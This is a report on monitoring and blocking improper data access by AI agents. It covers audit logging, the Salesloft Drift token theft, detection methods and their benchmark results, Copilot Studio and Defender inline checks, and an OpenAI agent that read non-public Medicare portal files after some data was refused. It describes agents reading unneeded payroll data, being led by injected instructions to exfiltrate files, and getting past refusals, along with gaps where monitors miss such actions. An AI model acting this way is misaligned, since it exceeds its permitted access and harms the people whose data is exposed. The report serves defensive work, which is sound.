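The investigator can then see that Ruth asked only for a headcount check and that the reporting agent chose to read the salaries.

This works only if Claude Code's tracing is already on and the developers of the reporting agent have made it log each incoming request and copy the trace identifier into the query's label. The records may also refer to Ruth differently, by email address in Claude Code's trace and by a long object ID in the token. The company therefore needs a table that matches the two, or a common event format that uses only one.

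The calling program supplies the trace identifier, so a faulty or malicious program could send a false one. The identifier is therefore useful for finding related records but is poor proof of who made a request.

The token identifier is better evidence than the trace identifier because Entra signs the token, but a program can use one token for many requests. The sample token in Microsoft's documentation is valid for about eight hours, so an agent making 30 calls an hour could use it for about 240 calls. In this case, the token identifier shows that Claude Code was acting for Ruth, and the trace identifier identifies the specific request.

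One request can also become several log entries. Salesforce gives a hypothetical example in which an intruder uses an employee's account to change 593 contacts. Salesforce assigns each call a Request Id, which an outside system can set itself so that investigators can match the two systems' logs. The intruder's software split the change into batches of 200, 193 and 200 contacts, each with a different Request Id, so a search for one Id would miss about two-thirds of the changed contacts. All three entries shared a Login Key, which Salesforce assigns to all activity from a login to the end of that session. The reporting agent could cause the same problem by running several queries for one question, so its developers should label every query, not just the first.

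### What a missing key costs

Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match records by account and time. Suppose 50 agents share one service account and each makes 30 calls an hour. Together they make 1,500 calls an hour, or 25 a minute. If the investigator knows the time of a suspicious request to within a minute either way, the two-minute window contains about 50 candidate calls. If each agent had its own account, the window would contain about one call from the agent in question.

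Narrowing the window to five seconds would leave only about two calls, but it could exclude the right one, because an agent may spend a minute on other steps between receiving a request and querying the database. The 50 is also an average. If many of the agents start work on the hour, a window at nine o'clock could contain several hundred calls.

The investigator can discard calls that didn't touch the salary table. If one call in ten reads that table, five calls remain, possibly from five agents working for five different employees. That may be enough to decide whom to interview, but not to accuse anyone.

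### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, an intruder stole data from many companies' Salesforce accounts using the access of Drift, a product from the sales-software company Salesloft. The Hacker News (2025) describes Drift as an AI chat agent. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, so Salesloft stored OAuth tokens that gave access to their data.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens.

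*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what followed. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce data. One series of queries counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. Others retrieved users' details and up to 10,000 support cases at a time. The intruder then searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data platform. The Hacker News reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

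Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesforce (2025) later disabled every connection between its platform and Salesloft's products, and on 7 September it said Drift would stay disconnected until further notice. Both Google and Salesforce said the theft did not result from a flaw in Salesforce's platform.

The accounts describe an intruder using Drift's tokens directly. They don't suggest that anyone manipulated Drift's language model, so a monitor that watched only Drift's conversations would probably have found nothing wrong.

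The intruder deleted the query jobs, but this didn't affect Salesforce's logs. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user" and to examine the log of queries. A customer could tell from the logs that somebody had used Drift's access, and often what data they had requested.

The account name did not distinguish Drift from the intruder, because both used the same connection. Tokens that identified both Drift and a particular employee would not have solved this, because a stolen copy would have carried the same identities.

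The network address was more useful. Salesloft said that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, and that customers should treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. This test is much stronger than searching for addresses already linked to the intruder. Of the 20 that Google published, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. But on 12 August the intruder logged in to the Salesforce account of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, from one of the other two, an AWS address, so a search for Tor traffic would have missed the login. Drift ran on AWS, so the address might also have seemed normal to anyone without Salesloft's list.

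The logs also recorded the user agent, a short text that a program sends to identify itself. One of the intruder's was "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which would stand out if Drift had never used it. Another was the standard text of a common Python library, which a company's own scripts might also send. An unfamiliar user agent is a reason to investigate, but a program can send any text, so a familiar one is weak evidence that the access was legitimate.

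If Drift had logged each request it sent to Salesforce with an identifier that Salesforce recorded too, investigators could also have checked Salesforce's log for queries missing from Drift's. A customer would have needed Salesloft's help to do this, because Salesloft ran Drift.

Identifying exactly which records the intruder took required more than the query text. Salesforce's query log shows what somebody requested, while its separate real-time log can include the IDs of the records returned. Customers without the paid monitoring add-on can ask Salesforce for certain logs from up to 30 days earlier. According to The Record, Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the theft on 23 August. A customer without the add-on who heard that day would have had about two weeks to request the logs from 8 August.

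## Deciding which accesses to flag

Agents need most of what they read, so a method for flagging accesses has to find a few improper reads among a great many proper ones. Its usefulness therefore depends mainly on how often it flags a proper read by mistake.

Suppose a company's agents make 200,000 reads a day, of which 20 are improper. A detector with 95% recall catches 19 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 199,980 proper reads, it raises about 2,000 false alarms. Only 19 of the roughly 2,019 alerts are then correct, a precision of 0.9%. At five minutes per alert, analysts would need about 168 hours to check one day's alerts.

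A detector that catches 19 of the 20 improper reads each day can raise only 19 false alarms a day if half its alerts are to be correct. That is a false alarm rate of 19 in 199,980 proper reads, or about 0.01%. Better recall hardly helps, since catching all 20 improper reads would add only one correct alert.

Security teams can use fixed rules, statistical baselines, comparison with the user's task, tracking of labelled data, and decoy records.

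### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares fields in a log entry, such as the agent's identity and the file's label, with predefined conditions and either flags the access or does not. For example, a rule could flag any access in which the HR assistant reads a file labelled "Highly Confidential". Analysts can easily see why such a rule raised an alert.

Rules suit agents with narrow tasks. For instance, the HR assistant's owner can list the files it needs. Nobody can do this for a coding agent that works on a different problem every day, so rules for such agents tend to be too strict, too loose or both.

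*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) ran 340 attacks, each while a coding agent tried to fix a real software fault. The attacks covered 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data or deleting system files. Each goal was introduced in four ways, including instructions in the prompt and a tool that secretly did more than it advertised. The agent also attempted 85 fixes with no attack.

One of the systems Joos and Pradel tested, AgentSpec, checks tool calls against fixed rules. It refused 26% of calls in the runs without attacks, largely because one rule blocked every command that started Python. Even so, 29% of the attacks succeeded. When the harmful action was inside a tool, 89% succeeded, because the call contained nothing for a rule to match. Joos and Pradel had to translate the rules for a different kind of agent, so rules written for that agent might do better. But AgentSpec's developers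 had tuned the rules to the collection of attacks that the test came from.

A list of permitted actions avoids the need to foresee every attack. When Joos and Pradel had their system deny every action not on such a list, no attack succeeded. But 46% of ordinary tool calls included at least one denied action, and the share of faults that the agent fixed fell from 73% to 8%. A company that used the same list to raise alerts would get one for nearly half of ordinary calls.

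### Baselines

A baseline describes an agent's past behaviour in numbers, such as how many records it reads in each run. A monitor compares a new run with this history by calculating

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

where x is the number of records in the new run. The standard deviation measures how far past runs typically were from their mean. The output is a score, and the security team chooses a threshold for alerts, often 3.

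A z-score measures how unusual a run is, but not whether the agent needed the data. Suppose an agent reads an average of 40 records per run, with a standard deviation of 10. A run that reads 400 has a z-score of (400 − 40) / 10 = 36, far above any sensible threshold, whether an intruder is copying the payroll or the agent is doing legitimate month-end work.

Adding the month-end run of 400 records to the 29 ordinary runs in the history raises the mean to 52 and the standard deviation to about 65. The next month-end run still scores 5.3 and raises an alert, but an improper run of 150 records, which would have scored 11 before, now scores 1.5 and raises no alert. A separate baseline for month-end runs is better, but after a year it would include only 12 runs.

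A count of records also misses small improper reads. If the HR assistant opens one salary spreadsheet in addition to the leave policy, its total barely changes. A baseline of the kinds of data an agent reads could flag the assistant's first access to a "Highly Confidential" file. But it would not flag the reporting agent if that agent had queried the salary table every month since the company deployed it, because the improper reads would be part of the baseline.

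New agents have no history, and a short history can be worse than none. If an agent's first two runs read 38 and 42 records, the mean is 40 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. A third run of 50 records then scores 3.5 and raises an alert, although it would score 1 with the standard deviation of 10 in the earlier example. Until a new agent has enough runs of its own, a company can use the history of similar agents or rely on fixed rules.

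An established agent's history can also suddenly stop being a useful guide to its behavior. Zhang and colleagues' paper on threat monitoring includes changes in an application's configuration and document index among the things to monitor. A change of model can have a large effect too. *OverAct*, by a different team (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), gave seven models the same requests and tools, and compared the number of tools each model called with the number the request required. DeepSeek-v3 called 1.18 times as many as necessary, and the newer DeepSeek-v4-Pro called 2.39 times as many. A company that switched from the older model to the newer one could see its agents' tool calls double without any change in the work.

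An agent's tool calls also depend on how the request is worded and which tools are available. In the OverAct tests, models called almost exactly the required tools when requests were precise, but 2.7 times as many when requests were vague. Excess calls also increased as the number of available tools rose from 4 to 24, then levelled off. A new prompt or connector can therefore make an old baseline misleading. It makes sense to record the model and prompt versions with every run and start a new baseline when either changes, although the new baseline will again have too little history at first.

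Errico and colleagues recommend anomaly detection for agents' traffic but warn that logging may not reveal attacks that resemble legitimate use. Zhang and colleagues' monitoring paper proposes scoring how much a request differs in meaning from past harmless requests. Neither paper tests its proposal, and Joos and Pradel's comparison didn't include a statistical baseline, so a company would have to measure the false alarm rate on its own agents.

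### Comparing the data with the task

All three payroll reads are permitted but unneeded. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a paper on agents in high-performance computing, argues that the relevant boundary is the delegated task rather than the user account, because a misdirected agent may use valid credentials to issue permitted commands.

A monitor can compare accesses with a task by estimating which data the user's request requires and flagging any tool call that reaches other data. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) represents the permitted accesses as a set of pairs, each made up of a tool or resource and an action on it. The set applies only while the task runs. For the monthly staff count, the set might contain only permission to read the staff list, so a query on the salary table would fall outside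 it.

Estimating which tools a request needs is the difficult part. OverAct avoided this by having people decide beforehand. Two annotators labelled 240 requests across eight areas, including HR, banking and healthcare, and the team then reworded these to make 720. The excess is the set of tools the model called minus the set the request needed. Every model made unneeded calls, with an average of about 0.7 per request.

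Zhang and colleagues explain the excess by supposing that a model acts as if missing a needed tool carries a penalty of c⁻ and calling an unneeded one carries a penalty of c⁺. It should then call any tool whose chance of being needed exceeds c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺). If the penalty for missing a tool is four times as large, the threshold is 1 / 5, so the model calls every tool with more than a 20% chance of being needed. More tools exceed that threshold when a request is vague. The team offers this as an interpretation, not as a description of what happens inside the models.

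People then judged 340 of the excess calls and considered 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. The unwanted share was 93.3% for precise requests and 63.9% for vague ones. So even a monitor that flagged exactly the calls that went beyond the literal request would raise more than a quarter of its alerts over calls that people didn't mind. A live monitor would do worse, because it would have to work without labelled requests.

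People also disagree with each other. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) reports 14,682 decisions by participants on whether to allow access to data or devices. Where the choice was a matter of preference, the share who refused ranged from 16% to 86% across tasks. A company can reduce this uncertainty by writing down what each agent is for.

A second language model usually estimates what the task requires. *MetaPermit* (2026) includes a simple version for comparison with its own method. The model receives the user's task and the agent's tool calls, checks whether the calls depart from what the user intended or leak private data, and returns "PERMIT" or "DENY".

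AgentBouncer, the system that Joos and Pradel built, compares the task with what happens on the computer. It intercepts system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. A list of permitted actions and a store of earlier decisions settle nearly all of them. For the rest, a language model receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's explanation and the requested action. It judges how necessary and how safe the action is:

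- If the action is unsafe, the model denies it, even if the task seems to need it.
- If the action is safe and clearly necessary, the model allows it.
- If the need is unclear, the model allows the action only if it is more certain that the action is safe.

Joos and Pradel also tested Drift, which writes a plan from the user's request and checks whether each tool call fits the plan.

| System | Basis for the decision | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tool calls flagged in runs without attacks |
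|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules on tool calls | 28.8% | 25.9% |
| Drift | Plan made from the task | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| AgentBouncer, with GPT-5.6 Luna | Task and system calls | 10.6% | 3.4% |
| AgentBouncer, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Task and system calls | 7.6% | 0.35% |

Drift rarely interfered with ordinary work, but it missed harmful actions inside tools and test programs because the tool calls looked normal. Comparing actions with the task also fails if someone has tampered with the task. In some runs, the attack had added an instruction to the task, and Drift made that instruction part of its plan.

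On the runs with attacks, AgentBouncer with GPT-5.6 Luna had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.93. The precision would not carry over to the company with 200,000 reads a day, because every run contained an attack, while only one in 10,000 of the company's reads is improper. If the false alarm rate of 3.4% per tool call also applied to reads, the company would get about 6,800 false alarms a day. Even the 0.35% rate would produce about 700, or 35 times the target of roughly 20. In the runs with attacks, 79% of false alarms came from harmless lookups in one system file, so a single exception would eliminate most of them.

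AgentBouncer's misses are a more serious problem for detecting the payroll reads. Most of the successful attacks did something that wasn't clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Claude Code opening Ruth's CSV is very similar. AgentBouncer's design also assumes that a coding agent is allowed to read sensitive files on the computer, as long as it doesn't expose them to untrusted outsiders.

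An agent's own explanation is weak evidence that it needed the data. Zhang and colleagues asked models to justify each planned tool call by reference to the user's words. With justification alone, unneeded calls would have reached 9% more private data. When the models also had to remove calls they couldn't justify, that exposure fell by 43%, but the share of needed tools they called also fell, from 94% to 89%. A monitor should therefore compare the access with the original request and treat the agent's reasons with caution.

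The same comparison can apply to individual details within a tool call. In *ToolMinimize* (2026), pattern-based detection of personal details reduced a measure of exposure by only 27.6%, because it missed implied details and kept unneeded ones in required fields. A method that considered what each call needed left much less exposed, and the tasks could still be completed.

Vendors have begun to sell tools that compare an agent's actions with its task. According to Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP*, the data-security company Bedrock Data says its product infers the purpose of a user's request and checks the agent's actions against that purpose. The company says this includes actions that are harmless individually but expose data together. The announcement gives no error rates and mentions no independent test.

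### Tracking labelled data to the output

Information-flow control tracks data from where an agent reads it to where it goes. Each piece of data has a label, such as "public" or "secret", and each tool accepts only certain labels. Combined data gets the most restrictive label among its sources. If an agent tries to send "secret" data through a tool that accepts only "public" data, the system raises an alert.

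If applied naively, this method flags every tool call made after a secret file enters the conversation, because the file could have influenced any of them. Researchers call this problem label creep. For example, once the HR assistant has opened the salary spreadsheet, all its later emails are labelled "secret", including one about parental leave.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, try to limit label creep by estimating which parts of the conversation matter for the next step:

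1. A screener selects the relevant parts of the conversation. One version of the screener is a second language model. The other uses a smaller model to measure how strongly each part influences the output.
2. The system combines the labels of the selected parts.
3. It hides any part with a more restrictive label from the agent's model.
4. The model proposes a tool call, and the system compares the combined label with the tool's limit.
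5. If the label exceeds the limit, the system asks the user to confirm the call.

If Sam Reed asks the HR assistant to email the leave policy to a new employee, the screener should select only the policy. The system then hides the salaries and allows the email. If Sam asks for a summary of pay, the screener should select the spreadsheet, and the email would need confirmation. If the screener wrongly fails to select the spreadsheet, the third step makes the task fail rather than letting the salaries leak.

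Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on 629 prompt-injection cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. It prevented every attack that violated the labelling policy and completed about 2% fewer tasks. In one case, the policy labelled the user's text as trusted although it contained a possible injection, so RTBAS didn't track it. When there was no attack, the version with a language-model screener completed about 10% fewer tasks than an agent without protection.

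Their test of accidental leaks is closer to the payroll problem. It consisted of 37 handmade tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking.

| Method | Unnecessary confirmations | Missed confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every tool call | 29.7% | 0% |
| Hide all private data and never ask | 0% | 51.4% |
| RTBAS, language-model screener | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| RTBAS, influence screener | 16.2% | 10.8% |

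The paper's definitions of the two error rates are swapped, but its discussion of the results makes the meaning clear. The language-model screener was clearly better than asking every time, but 8.1% of 37 is only three tasks. A test this small can't show whether a method approaches a false alarm rate of 0.01%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, a team would need about 30,000 legitimate reads without a false alarm.

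*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies outsiders who try to persuade a personal agent to reveal someone's private records. Many earlier defences instruct the agent's own model to check for consent, but the paper found that these instructions often fail when a request for private data looks like ordinary shared work. Under one such defence, agents leaked 52.2% of the sensitive items when the request came through a shared document.

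Their system, FlowSeal, runs its checks outside the agent's model. Software records which protected records the agent has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the destination is unknown, a separate language model receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and decides whether the text reveals anything from them. Leakage fell to 0.5% in the shared-document test and ranged from 0% to 3.3% across all eight attacks. When Shim and colleagues turned off interception, leakage in the shared-document test rose to 28.4%, so most of the protection came from the software rather than instructions to the agent.

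FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%. But when the owner was willing to share the data, only 32.7% of the authorised information reached the recipient, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often. A company using FlowSeal for payroll would need to check that managers could still get the figures they were entitled to.

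Most of these tests used simulated applications. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one attack leaked 34.7% of the sensitive items under an earlier checking system and none under FlowSeal. The separate model mainly struggled with paraphrases, such as "just under 95 thousand" for Dana Okafor's salary, which it could miss. It also sometimes blocked harmless text that mentioned a protected record by name.

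Tracking misses unlabelled data, such as the CSV export, and it raises an alert when data is about to go somewhere, not when the agent reads it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, make the same choice in their formula for over-exposed data:

over-exposed = (sent − (necessary ∪ intended)) ∩ retrieved

"Sent" is the data that reached the final tool, "necessary" is what that tool needed, "intended" is what the user asked to send, and "retrieved" is everything the agent read. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked an agent to email a payment's date and amount to an auditor. The agent also sent the card number and security code, so those two items were over-exposed. If the agent had read the card number but not sent it, the formula would not have counted it as over-exposed.

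AgentRaft tests agents before release by generating requests that make them pass data between tools. It tracks the data and has several language models vote on what was necessary. In a test environment based on 6,675 real tools, Lin and colleagues found over-exposure in 57% of the possible chains of tools. This suggests companies could find many problems before deployment, although the models' votes determined what counted as over-exposed.

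### Decoy records

A decoy is a fake record, file or table that no task needs. The monitor checks the access log against a list of decoys and raises an alert if an agent accessed any of them. Ordinary work should rarely touch a decoy, so the false alarm rate could be very low. The method also needs no history and no estimate of the task.

When a decoy file fails, it is usually because the agent reads real data and never touches the decoy. For example, a decoy called "Executive pay 2026" on the HR team's SharePoint site would expose an agent that opened every file about pay, but not one that opened only the real salary spreadsheet.

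A decoy inside the real data is harder to avoid but also harder to monitor. If the company adds an invented employee to the salary table, the reporting agent's query returns that row along with the others, but BigQuery's audit log doesn't list the rows that a query returned. The company would have to search the tool's result or the agent's later messages for the invented name. The extra row would also make the monthly staff count one too high unless somebody excluded it.

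Backup programs and search indexers read decoys along with other files, so a monitor has to exclude their accounts. A coding agent that searches a whole folder for a date format may also open a decoy salary file there, even if it isn't looking for salary data. Joos and Pradel's comparison included no systems that used decoys, so it offers no evidence of how often decoys would catch an agent.

### The three payroll reads

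The methods give different results for the HR assistant's read of the salary spreadsheet, the reporting agent's query of the salary table, and Claude Code's read of Ruth's CSV:

| Method | HR assistant | Reporting agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Yes, if a rule covers this agent and label | Yes, if a rule covers this agent and the salary column | Yes, if a rule covers the file's name or path |
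| Baseline of volume | No | No, if it runs the same query every month | Probably not |
| Baseline of data types | Yes, the first time | No, if it has always read the table | Only if the monitor recognises the file as payroll data |
| Comparison with the task | Probably | Probably | Uncertain |
| Tracking to the output | Only if salaries go to a tool or person not cleared for them | Perhaps, depending on the label | No, because the file has no label |
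| Decoy | Only if it opens the decoy | Only if it reads the decoy | Only if it opens the decoy |

These are predictions from how the methods work, not test results. Fixed rules do well partly because the company already knows about these three reads. Comparing reads with the task is more promising for reads nobody has foreseen. Its result is least certain for Claude Code, which could plausibly have a reason to check real dates before changing the script.

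Tracking could raise a false alarm over the reporting agent. If the whole salary table is labelled "secret", the staff count is also labelled "secret", although it reveals nobody's pay. If each column has its own label, the system can treat a count based only on the department column as harmless, but it then raises no alert about the unneeded salaries in the agent's conversation.

Requiring two methods to agree would reduce false alarms. If two detectors each had 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors were unrelated, both would flag about 18 of the 20 improper reads and 20 of the proper ones, so nearly half the alerts would be correct. But real detectors often make related errors. For example, a baseline and a model that compares the access with the agent's normal task could both flag an unusual but legitimate request from the finance director.

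A more dependable approach is to check fewer reads. Suppose only 2,000 of the 200,000 daily reads involve labelled payroll data, and these include all 20 improper ones. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, applied only to those reads, would raise 19 correct alerts and about 20 false alarms. The company could then meet its target with a detector that would raise about 2,000 false alarms if applied to all 200,000 reads. But selecting reads by label misses unlabelled files such as Ruth's CSV, so the detector would never check Claude Code's read of it unless the company also selected files by name, location or content.

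## Checking before an access and detecting it afterwards

An inline check runs before an action and can stop it, whereas an alert that the HR assistant has read the salary spreadsheet comes after the assistant already has the figures. However, an inline check has to decide while the agent, and often an employee, is waiting, and without knowing what the action will return.

### Copilot Studio's real-time protection

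Microsoft lets a company connect its Copilot Studio agents to an outside security service, which can be Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or the company's own program. Microsoft describes the exchange in a guide for developers:

1. The orchestrator, the part of the agent that chooses each step, plans a tool call.
2. Before running the tool, Copilot Studio sends the service the tool's name and proposed inputs, the user's message, recent chat and the outputs of earlier tools. It also sends identifiers for the agent and user, and can include the agent's reason for choosing the tool.
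3. The service returns a field called blockAction, set to true or false, and can add an explanation.
4. If the value is false, the agent runs the tool and the user notices nothing. If it is true, the tool doesn't run, and the agent stops and tells the user.

In Microsoft's example, an agent plans to email a customer and blind-copy an unknown address. The service blocks the email and gives the unknown address as the reason.

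The service has one second to answer. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens if it doesn't. The setup instructions say an administrator can choose whether a late answer or an error blocks the request or lets the agent continue, which is the default. But a note on the same page says the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second, and the developer guide says the same. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the manual for a product that uses this interface, says the administrator's setting applies. That is probably correct, but a company that chooses "block" should test it with a service that never answers.

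Copilot Studio runs the check only for agents with generative orchestration, in which a language model chooses the steps, and skips it for "classic" agents. Microsoft (2026) says the check runs before every tool, topic (a prepared piece of conversation) and search of the agent's knowledge sources. The IT company itelio reposted a Microsoft notice that gave 10 December 2025 as the date of general availability, but Microsoft's setup instructions carry a preview warning.

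### What the service can and cannot stop

Suppose Sam Reed asks the HR assistant about parental leave, and the assistant plans to search the HR team's SharePoint site. The service receives the search terms, which look harmless, and allows the search. The results could then include passages from the salary spreadsheet as well as the leave policy. The service couldn't have detected this, because it allowed the search before any files had been selected.

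CrowdStrike's manual confirms that Copilot Studio calls the service before a tool runs, not after. If the assistant next plans an email, the service receives that email along with the search results and can find the salaries in them. If the assistant answers Sam instead, it makes no further tool call, so this interface provides no further check.

The service is more likely to catch the attempt if the assistant plans to open a named file, since "Salaries 2026.xlsx" would appear among the inputs. The documented request has no field for a sensitivity label, so the service would have to look up the label itself within the one-second limit. It also can't remove the salaries from a call and let the rest through, because the interface accepts only a decision on the whole call.

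Two Microsoft scenarios show the difference between blocking an agent's access to sensitive data and blocking what it does with the data afterwards. In one, hidden instructions in an email cause a finance agent to plan a search for unrelated sensitive data, and Defender blocks the search. In the other, an instruction planted in a SharePoint document leads an agent to read a confidential file and try to email the contents to an outsider. Defender blocks the email, but the agent has already read the file. Microsoft presents these as realistic scenarios, not test results, and gives no error rates.

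A blocked call doesn't always produce an alert. If a company hasn't connected its Microsoft 365 data, Defender still blocks suspicious calls, but the alerts don't appear in the Defender portal, according to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*. A security team could then miss an agent that tried to reach payroll files all week. Microsoft says Copilot Studio logs every exchange with Defender, so the team could search those logs instead.

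The company can't choose which data Copilot Studio sends to the service. If an earlier tool call returned salaries, the service receives them too, and an outside provider may store them in another region.

Microsoft says Defender can inspect and block tool calls by agents that a company manages through Microsoft Agent 365. Copilot Studio agents get additional blocking and alerts, while Foundry agents get only additional alerts, which arrive shortly after the activity. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* reports that protection for agents running on Windows computers was still in public preview.

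### Data loss prevention rules, perimeters and hooks

A DLP rule can stop an access without any judgement about the agent's plan. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a rule that keeps Microsoft 365 Copilot from using email from outside the company. An administrator sets the condition once, and the rule applies whatever the user asks. The result is predictable, but a rule against payroll files would also stop a payroll manager who had a good reason to ask for a summary.

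A cloud perimeter such as Google's VPC Service Controls would block the reporting agent from copying the salary table to a project outside the perimeter, but would allow the agent's monthly query on the same table because that query stays inside it.

A hook in a coding agent is closest to Copilot Studio's check, because it also receives the planned tool call and can block it. Defender for Endpoint has a preview feature that uses hooks in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Microsoft says the feature inspects the user's prompt, each planned tool call and each tool's response. The check on responses is an advantage over Copilot Studio's interface. For example, if a web page contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords, Defender can stop the agent after it fetches the page but before it acts on the instruction.

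Defender checks for prompt injection at these points. If Claude Code opens Ruth Adeyemi's salary export to look at some dates, Defender would probably allow it, because nobody has injected anything. To block that read, the company would need its own hook that checks file paths.

| Check | Basis for the decision | Payroll access it could stop | Payroll access it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio's real-time protection | The planned call and the conversation so far | HR assistant emails salaries to an outsider | HR assistant's search for leave policies also returns salaries |
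| DLP rule | The item's label or content | HR assistant reads the labelled spreadsheet | HR assistant reads an unlabelled copy |
| Cloud perimeter | The origin and destination of the request | Reporting agent copies the salary table to an outside project | Reporting agent reads the table inside the perimeter |
| Company's own hook in Claude Code | The planned call, including any file path | Claude Code opens Ruth's CSV directly | A script that Claude Code runs opens the CSV |

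### Delay, wrongly stopped work and missed accesses

An inline check delays every action, including harmless ones. If a check takes 0.3 seconds and a coding agent makes 200 tool calls to complete a request, the employee waits an extra minute. A time limit keeps the delay down but restricts the methods a company can use. Dobrovolskyi's document classifier took about 4.4 seconds per document, which was too slow for Copilot Studio's time limit. Looking up an existing label could easily take less than a second.

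The company also has to decide whether to allow or block a read when the security service answers too late. Suppose its agents make 200,000 reads a day and 1% of the checks come back late. Allowing those reads by default lets 2,000 a day go ahead unchecked, while blocking them stops 2,000 reads that are nearly all legitimate.

False alarms do more harm when they stop work than when they go to an analyst. An agent usually needs many tool calls to finish a task, and one wrong block can end the task. If a check wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls and its errors are independent, a 50-call task has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of finishing without a wrong block. The other 40% of tasks fail or need a person's help. Even at 0.35%, the lower of the two rates that Joos and Pradel measured for AgentBouncer, about 16% of such tasks would have at least one wrong block.

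A higher threshold for blocking reduces this damage but lets more improper accesses through. The company can use two thresholds, so that the check blocks only the clearest cases and sends the doubtful ones to an analyst as alerts.

Alerting after an access is better than blocking it when the evidence is weak or only becomes clear over several actions. For example, an agent that opens one employee's file is probably doing its job, but one that opens 300 in an afternoon may not be, and a check before the first file could not detect that pattern. An alert also makes sense when a mistaken block would do more harm than the read, as it might if the payroll system's own agent were stopped the day before payday. A monitor that runs after the access can also examine what the tool returned, and it can use a slower classifier because the agent doesn't have to wait for the result.

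Blocking is better when the company can't undo the harm. If an agent reads a password it didn't need, somebody may still have time to change it after an alert ten minutes later. If the agent sends everyone's salary to the whole staff, an alert can't undo the disclosure. The HR assistant's task never requires salaries, so a fixed rule that blocks the labelled spreadsheet should rarely interfere with its work. Claude Code may have a reason to open many kinds of file, so the company could allow reads, send an alert for payroll files and block transfers to unknown servers.

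Microsoft recommends starting Defender's hook feature in audit mode, which records detections and raises alerts but lets the action continue. A company can then count how many legitimate actions the feature would have blocked, without interrupting employees' work. However, attacks also continue during the trial.

### The Australian Medicare portal case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. The agent had already been refused some of the data it asked for. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct much of what followed.

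| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files on the portal (early on 19 June in Australia) |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the access in a review of its models' past activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency |
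| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay before OpenAI's email at 84 days. OpenAI didn't know about the access for the first 54 days, and for the other 30 it knew but hadn't told the agency. Better detection could have shortened only the first period. OpenAI attributed the second to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

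OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

Services Australia hadn't detected the access itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The refusals might have helped, since a refusal followed by a successful read elsewhere is a warning sign. But according to the November documents, the agent first tried the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a separate agency, then the Medicare portal. If so, neither agency's log would have contained both events, though OpenAI's record of the agent's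 run should have. In earlier accounts, the refusal happened at the portal itself, in which case Services Australia could have connected the two events.

The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". He also described the agents' visits to three other government sites, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, as normal use of public information. That assurance may have been premature. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the state's premier said an OpenAI agent had accessed a research database at the bureau.

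OpenAI found the Medicare access only by reviewing old records. The review covered billions of evaluation and training runs and began after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. A review like this can find accesses that no alert caught if the company has kept the records, but the agent may have had the data for weeks by then.

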